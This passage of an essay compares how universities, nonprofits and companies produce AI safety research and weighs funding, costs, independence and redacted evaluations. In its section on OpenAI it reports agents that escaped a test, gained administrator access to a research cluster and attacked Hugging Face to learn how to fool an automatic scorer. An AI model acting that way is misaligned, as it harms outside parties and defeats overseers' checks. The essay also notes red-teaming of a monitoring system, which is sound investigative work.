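| Emerging Technology Observatory | 1 | 1 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Delaney and colleagues | not counted | 0, unless the company's website carries the paper |
| Conference study, by leading organisation | 1 | 0 |
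| Conference study, by any affiliation | 1 | 1 |

Another option is to put joint papers in a separate class, as *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) does.

The method of crediting papers makes a big difference to the counts. When the conference study credited each paper to the organisation that led it, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, came first with 48 papers, and Google DeepMind had 42. When it counted any affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first method also favoured training programmes, which could get credit for a paper that mentioned them only in its acknowledgements.

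Lists of known safety organisations can introduce another bias. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) built part of its collection from the papers of 35 selected laboratories and some individual authors, which makes it easier to miss professors who are not listed. There may be many such professors. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the conference study could check, only 150 had a link to an organisation or funder on the study's list. This fits Gavin Leech's argument that academics contribute more to safety than the field's insiders assume, at least as measured by papers.

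### From papers to citations

Strauss and colleagues also counted citations. Their figures for all research on generative AI, of which safety is only a part, show how much the measure matters:

| Organisation | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
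| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Carnegie Mellon had almost 14 times as many papers as OpenAI, but slightly fewer citations. OpenAI and Anthropic had the fewest papers but the most citations per paper. The six universities had 795 safety papers and the five companies had 383. Dividing credit for joint papers reduced these totals to 438 and 255, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

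Citation counts don't show that the companies' research is ten times as good. People often cite a company's paper because they use its model, and a few papers account for a large share of the citations. The data leave out one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found that industry-funded research is more insular, so some of its citations may come from a fairly closed group of researchers.

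### Work that never becomes a paper

Universities do well in counts of papers partly because academics need papers to get jobs. Academics also tend to write the first draft. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most joint papers at two leading conferences had an academic as first author. Counts that assign each paper to the first author's employer therefore give the university full credit for those papers, even if a company's engineers built the system described.

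Companies leave much of their work unpublished. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons: publishing a safety method that also improves a product may help competitors, details of a defence may help attackers, and researchers sometimes don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. They found no company papers on how to control an AI system that its developers don't trust, but companies may have been working on this privately. Strauss and colleagues found that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, and noted press reports that the company was deliberately holding papers back.

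Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, is an extreme case. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), it has raised $3 billion and has about 50 employees, but its public output seems to consist of a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. Its paper count would be zero whether it had made great progress or none.

Counts of conference papers also understate the output of nonprofits, because many of them publish reports and blog posts instead. The conference study found nine papers on AI control, Redwood's main subject, in eight years, while the 2025 shallow review lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year. But the review's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and one reader pointed out that an AI appeared to have invented the titles of three listed works, although the links were correct.

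### What a year of research costs

Output per person would be a fairer measure, but no one knows how many people each organisation has. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organisations in September 2025. Its list has about 90 people at four large AI companies, 135 in university groups, 50 in government, and 325 at nonprofits and start-ups or working alone.

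The figures came mostly from organisations' websites. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10. The figure for companies depends even more on definitions. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, adjust models' behaviour after their main training. Whether they count as safety researchers is debatable, since the same work makes a chatbot both safer and more pleasant to use. For a smaller research area, in which weak models supervise stronger ones, the review estimates 2 to 20 people.

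The nonprofits METR and FAR.AI can be compared because both have public budgets and employ technical researchers. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page on a website about charities, puts METR's 2025 spending at $8.2 million. Impala's *FAR AI INC* puts FAR.AI's 2024 budget at about $7.1 million. Dividing these figures by the growth analysis's estimates of 31 people at METR and 15 at FAR.AI gives about $265,000 per person per year at METR and $473,000 at FAR.AI.

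FAR.AI therefore looks almost 80% more expensive, but each of these corrections could change that:

- FAR.AI's budget also pays for its conferences and shared office. If research takes less than 56% of its budget, its research costs less per person than METR's.
- The estimate of FAR.AI's staff may be too low. An error as large as the one at the Berkeley centre would mean 27 people instead of 15, which would remove the whole difference.
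- METR uses a significant amount of free access to AI companies' models, which its budget doesn't show. This would have to be worth about $6.5 million a year to close the gap by itself, which seems a lot, but a smaller amount would help.

Apart Research, which runs research programmes for newcomers to the field, may have the lowest cost per person. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Annual Budget* gives a 2025 fundraising target of $954,800 for a staff of eight, or about $119,000 each. The growth analysis lists 30 people at Apart, which would lower the figure to about $32,000 each, but that count may include people whom Apart doesn't pay.

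A low cost per person is no use if the work is poor, so a donor would also want to compare output. Epoch AI (2026) reports more than 100 outputs in 2025, when it raised over $10 million. That is very roughly $100,000 raised per output. METR would need about 82 outputs a year to match that on its budget, and it could get closer without doing more research by splitting its long reports into short posts.

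Much of METR's work wouldn't fit such a count. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests of new models, help with AI companies' safety policies, and contributions to two standards, one on what companies should disclose to show that their own tests are rigorous and one on testing by outsiders. METR's measurements of AI progress also supported the view that led ARIA to cancel its £18 million laboratory competition, an effect that no citation database would record.

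### How to measure a tool

The obvious measure for the checker is how many people use it. The number of separate teams that ran it on a model in the past month would be a better guide than downloads, which are easy to count but misleading, since one company's automatic system may download the same program thousands of times. Counting teams still favours tools for common problems, though, and a checker that only three AI developers need could be very valuable.

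Maintenance is easier to measure than one might expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. When somebody releases a new open model, an outsider can count the days until the checker works on it. The team could shorten that time by supporting each new model badly, so the outsider should also run a few standard tests.

Adoption of a tool by AI developers matters most for safety, but developers control most of the evidence about it. A company may announce that it runs a checking tool before every release and then ignore the results. A more useful record would show how often a bad result led the company to delay or change a model.

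The number of faults a tool finds is a poor measure of the tool, because it includes trivial faults and falls when models improve. An evaluator could instead hide known faults in a set of test models and count how many each tool finds. If the evaluator plants 50 and one tool finds 40 while another finds 25, the first is better at finding faults of that kind, as long as it doesn't raise many more false alarms. But the planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody has seen the real ones yet.

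No public database seems to record these things for safety tools from different kinds of institution. The cases described earlier, such as Lean's, are still the best evidence on tools.

### What a fair test would need

A funder could compare institutional forms properly by finding teams willing to work in any of them and randomly assigning each team to a university, a nonprofit or a company. The teams would need similar projects and budgets. The funder would have to publish every failure and wait long enough to see whether anyone used the tools, which probably means at least five years for a three-year project.

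Such a trial would be very expensive. Suppose 10% of projects succeed in one form and 20% in another. The funder would need about 200 projects in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At $5 million per project, that would cost $2 billion, more than all 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026. If the success rates were 10% and 40%, about 30 projects in each form would be enough, at a cost of $300 million. So a trial with large engineering projects could detect only very big differences.

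Manifund describes no such test at any of the 13 funders. The Alignment Project comes closest, because it gave grants to different kinds of organisation under one set of rules. But it chose the strongest proposals and didn't try to match them, so a comparison of its grants may set a university's mathematics project against a nonprofit's engineering project.

Some funders keep records that would help show what grants produce. Manifund hosts a small scheme, grantmaking.ai, which has published the results of a round in which it funded 33 of 581 applicants. Researchers could later compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed. Manifund also publishes grants on its own platform, along with the grantmakers' stated reasons for choosing them.

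Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, however, says that a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its first example is Timaeus, which started with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Judging a whole portfolio by a few successes is reasonable, but it can't show whether Timaeus would have done better at a university. The $160 million that Resolution then received is money for future research rather than a result.

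A cheaper improvement would be for funders to ask every recipient for a one-page report at the end of a grant on what the team tried to build, whether it worked and who uses it now. They would have to publish the reports from failed projects too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 115 grants in its main 2026 round. At that rate, it could collect nearly 600 reports in five years.

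## What disclosures and disputes show about accountability and independence

Suppose the team building the three-year checker gets it working and finds that a popular AI model lacks a safety property its developer promised. The developer is due to list on a stock exchange in a month. Whether the public hears about the fault may depend on who pays the team, who gave it access to the model, where its engineers hope to work next, and who owns shares in the developer. An organisation can be free of one of these influences and still be badly exposed to another.

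### Money from a few donors

Manifund's rough estimates are that Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of what 13 funders gave in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its share is falling as new donors arrive, but the largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, and the two will together give about two-thirds of the 2026 total.

Some nonprofits depend on Coefficient far more than that. The *Funders* page of the research group Epoch AI lists the size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. These donations total about $50 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient. Epoch also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower. Redwood Research is in a similar position. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described it as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and Coefficient later said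 it had given Redwood more than $70 million in support over two years.

METR is an exception. It thanks more than a dozen funders by name, and Coefficient isn't among them. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, almost nine times what it spent in 2025. A single donor therefore couldn't close it quickly by withdrawing support.

Concentrated funding also leaves decisions with very few people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they direct the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each is responsible for an average of roughly $30 million to $60 million. A patient donor can be very good for risky engineering, because one person who trusts a team can keep funding it after a failure. But a founder who falls out with two or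 three grantmakers may have nowhere else to apply.

### When the donors' money comes from AI

Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The increase depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. In early November 2026, Anthropic planned to list later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Semafor calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects much of the new money to pass through it. Coefficient could then depend on donors whose company its grantees investigate.

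A donor's shares in an AI company might bias the research they fund less than it seems. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of the company's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $50 million, of which one nonprofit gets $2 million. If the nonprofit publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 10%, the donor's giving falls by $5 million, and the nonprofit's part of that loss is only $200,000. It would lose the whole $2 million if the finding annoyed the donor enough to withdraw the grant.

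The bigger problem may be that a serious AI accident could halve the value of AI companies, which would shrink safety funding just when the public most needed investigators.

Something similar happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had started making grants only that year, and AI safety was one of its main causes. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and it never paid Redwood's. Some organisations that had already received grants worried they might have to return them, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover its gifts. FTX's founder had committed fraud, which made the collapse unusually sudden. An ordinary fall in share prices would be slower, but a nonprofit that had hired people because of a promised grant would still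 have to let them go.

Stock market listings could eventually reduce this exposure, because donors can sell listed shares and buy assets unrelated to AI. A donor who keeps the shares and gives away a little each year remains exposed.

### A withdrawn grant

A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may not make a nonprofit less dependent on Coefficient's main donors. Jaan Tallinn has long funded SFF, and part-time evaluators recommend who should receive the money. In 2026, SFF added a second funder for its main round, Dustin Moskovitz, who also supplies much of Coefficient's money. According to Manifund, Tallinn is contributing $34.1 million to the round and Moskovitz $29 million.

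Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises SFF's process, wrote in September that the round had also caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators recommended. It had asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and had wrongly said in earlier messages that this panel could approve or veto grants.

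SFF has named only four of the nine panel members. One of them, FAR.AI, has received SFF money. Applicants therefore can't tell whether a competitor advised against them. Academic reviewers are often anonymous competitors too, but a rejected NIH applicant at least gets the written reviews.

On 30 September, SFF published its recommendations, which included a grant to the researcher John Wentworth. Three days later it withdrew the grant, saying it had since learned of public statements by him that were contrary to its values. It had already paid an earlier grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Private donors may choose whom they support, and SFF announced the decision openly, but its stated reason did not concern the quality of the research. A researcher who saw this might reasonably become more careful about speaking in public, even on subjects far from those Wentworth had discussed.

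### What Anthropic let METR see, and what it removed

METR relies on AI companies for data but not for funding. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw data on training and computing power, read test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

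Under the terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. METR's report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

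The access was still valuable because it let outsiders correct Anthropic's account of itself just before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure on the same index was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to KSL, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one understated the acceleration.

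METR had criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later, so evaluators don't always lose access after a harsh review.

The most damaging redaction covered the part of METR's work that readers most needed to check. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, which matters a great deal for predicting AI. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR had changed its view of these obstacles several times as it learned more, and other specialists might have changed it again.

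ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. This argument is serious, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a particular fact for safety or to protect its profits, and it may often have had both reasons. Anthropic could let a second group, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed with METR.

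Not every company review removes this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Information about what makes AI research faster is probably more sensitive than most. Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

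### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days but let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

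The investigators published their own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and also suggested changes to its emphasis and tone. The investigators were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported that it hadn't, apart from removals they noted in the text. OpenAI published a separate report on the same day, 26 August, which the investigators had not seen and did not vouch for.

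So redaction did much less harm here than at Anthropic, but the agreement was much narrower. It allowed seven questions about the agents' behaviour, mostly during one week. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and how good its own investigation was. Platformer notes that between 13 and 19 July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's report discusses this only briefly, and the outside investigators weren't allowed to study it.

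A month earlier, METR had published a list of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and could talk to staff, but they could not run the unreleased model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse it, including one that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the model analysing the text did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously.

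Even so, the investigators corrected most earlier reports, which had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have released these details.

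The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had its own records and later published a technical account that included lines of code. In its own report, OpenAI left out the code and the exact prompt it had given the agents. An outsider with independent evidence is a strong check on a company, but there is one only when the harm reaches someone outside the company.

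Some readers objected that the inquiry should not be called independent because OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time. That is partly fair. In October, though, one METR employee and one Redwood employee reported several new weaknesses they had found during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. Access therefore continued after an embarrassing report. It is harder to know about evaluators whom companies never invited, or who lost access and kept quiet in the hope of regaining it.

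### OpenAI as a donor and as a customer

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project is about a fifth of the total, enough for 12 projects of average size. Business Today quotes OpenAI's assurance that its money does not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects. This assurance is believable because AISI runs the selection and several other donors contribute. But selection rules cannot prevent self-censorship, and a professor who hopes for more OpenAI money later might avoid a project that would embarrass the company.

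OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch didn't disclose this publicly until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. In January 2025, critics learned that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which a developer could use to train a model for the test.

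Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had restricted disclosure until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. Epoch was withholding a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen so that it could check the company's results.

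When Epoch later tested the public version of o3, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. It does show why a developer shouldn't be the only one able to run a test.

OpenAI publicly gave money to the Alignment Project and doesn't choose the projects. With FrontierMath, it was a customer that saw the test in advance, and its contract kept others from knowing this. A safety team can learn more from this difference than from the size of either payment. If an AI company helped pay for the checker, the team should insist on naming the company from the first day and on keeping some test cases hidden from it.

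Before accepting a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It now publishes a list of the companies it works for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list includes two more jobs for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch discloses the size of the donations it receives but not of these contracts, so readers can't tell how much income it would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

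Companies can also support research with computing instead of cash. According to Manifund, Nvidia promised in October 2026 to give computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about seven times the size of the Alignment Project. A group that builds its tools around free computing may find it hard to switch to another provider when the offer ends.

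### Colleagues and shareholders

People often move between funders, evaluators and companies. Michael Belinsky ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme until July 2026, then joined the OpenAI Foundation. METR's staff page now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the OpenAI inquiry as Redwood's chief scientist. Alumni of the MATS training programme make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

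Evaluators benefit from hiring people who have worked inside AI companies, because they know which records to ask for and which excuses to doubt. But an evaluator who hopes to join the company they are assessing may go easy on it without being told or paid to. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed would help, but it would also make evaluation jobs less attractive to people who are already hard to recruit.

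Shares create a more measurable conflict. An employee whose savings are mostly company stock would lose money if a safety finding delayed a product. Many people in company laboratories are in this position, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release. A very dangerous release could also ruin the value of their shares. They may be honest whatever their financial interest, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

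The OpenAI Foundation combines several of these channels. Its wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its programme on AI resilience. The foundation may well fund excellent work, but a nonprofit that planned to investigate OpenAI would be unwise to rely on its funding.

Independent organisations can own AI shares too. Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor companies, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a group that studies the growth of AI, but it would be a worse idea for one whose findings could move those companies' share prices.

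### What the safeguards cover

METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations given or directed by the staff of leading ones. This largely removes the influence of company money and shares. METR still depends on companies for access, because they decide what it can see and give it free use of their models. With $71 million in new commitments, it could probably pay for much of that use, but paying would not entitle it to see a company's internal data.

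Coefficient's plan to donate its equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation stops it from profiting directly when one of those companies does well, but it may still profit indirectly. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a cash grant of $212 million to the same charity. If it planned to give another $200 million, but then donated $50 million in shares and cut the cash to $150 million, the charity would be no better off and Coefficient would have $50 million more for its other grants, including those for AI. There is no sign that Coefficient intends this, but it could rule this out by promising to donate shares on top of its planned cash grants. The policy is also only a default, and it covers Coefficient's investments rather than all its donors' wealth.

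The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. As Manifund describes the rule, though, it doesn't exclude people who have made money by investing in AI companies. Astralis publishes no totals for its giving and accepts no unsolicited applications. It may be one of the more independent funders, but outsiders can see relatively little of what it does.

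Pooled funds protect recipients from the anger of any one donor, since the fund can carry on without that donor's money, but they also give a lot of power to whoever runs them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time staff member and has no open application process. Different pools may also share donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz both give to SFF and Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz also funds Coefficient, so a nonprofit with grants from all three could still depend mostly on two people.

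A separate board helps if a funder or parent company wants to suppress a result. Redwood's early board included one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, who would have had a conflict of interest in such a dispute. Directors with no ties to donors or AI companies can tell staff to publish and can protect an unpopular manager. But they can't replace a lost grant or make a company restore access to its servers. The checker's team would therefore need several unrelated donors as well as an independent board. It would also need a contract, signed before it sees a company's model, that lets it publish the overall result and say when the company has removed something important.

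Most forms also leave somebody with the power to keep a result quiet without formally forbidding its publication:

| Form | Who can stop the work | Who sees the results | Who could suppress them |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | The grant funder, especially at renewal; the university | Anyone, once the group publishes | The researchers themselves; a company that supplied data or model access under contract |
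| Philanthropic nonprofit | Its board; a main donor, by not renewing | Its donors, and the public if it publishes | Its managers; a company with the right to redact |
| Focused research organisation | Its board; donors who release money in stages | Anyone who uses the finished tool, if the team releases it | The board; whoever takes over the tool |
| ARPA-style agency | The programme director; the government, through the budget | The agency, and the public if the agency or the teams publish | The agency, especially one exempt from freedom of information law, as ARIA mostly is |
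| Company laboratory | The company's managers | Managers, and any outsiders they invite | Managers, unless staff speak out or a victim has its own evidence |
| Safety start-up | Its founders and investors; a large customer, by leaving | Paying customers, and the public if the company publishes | The founders, to protect sales; customers, through confidentiality terms |
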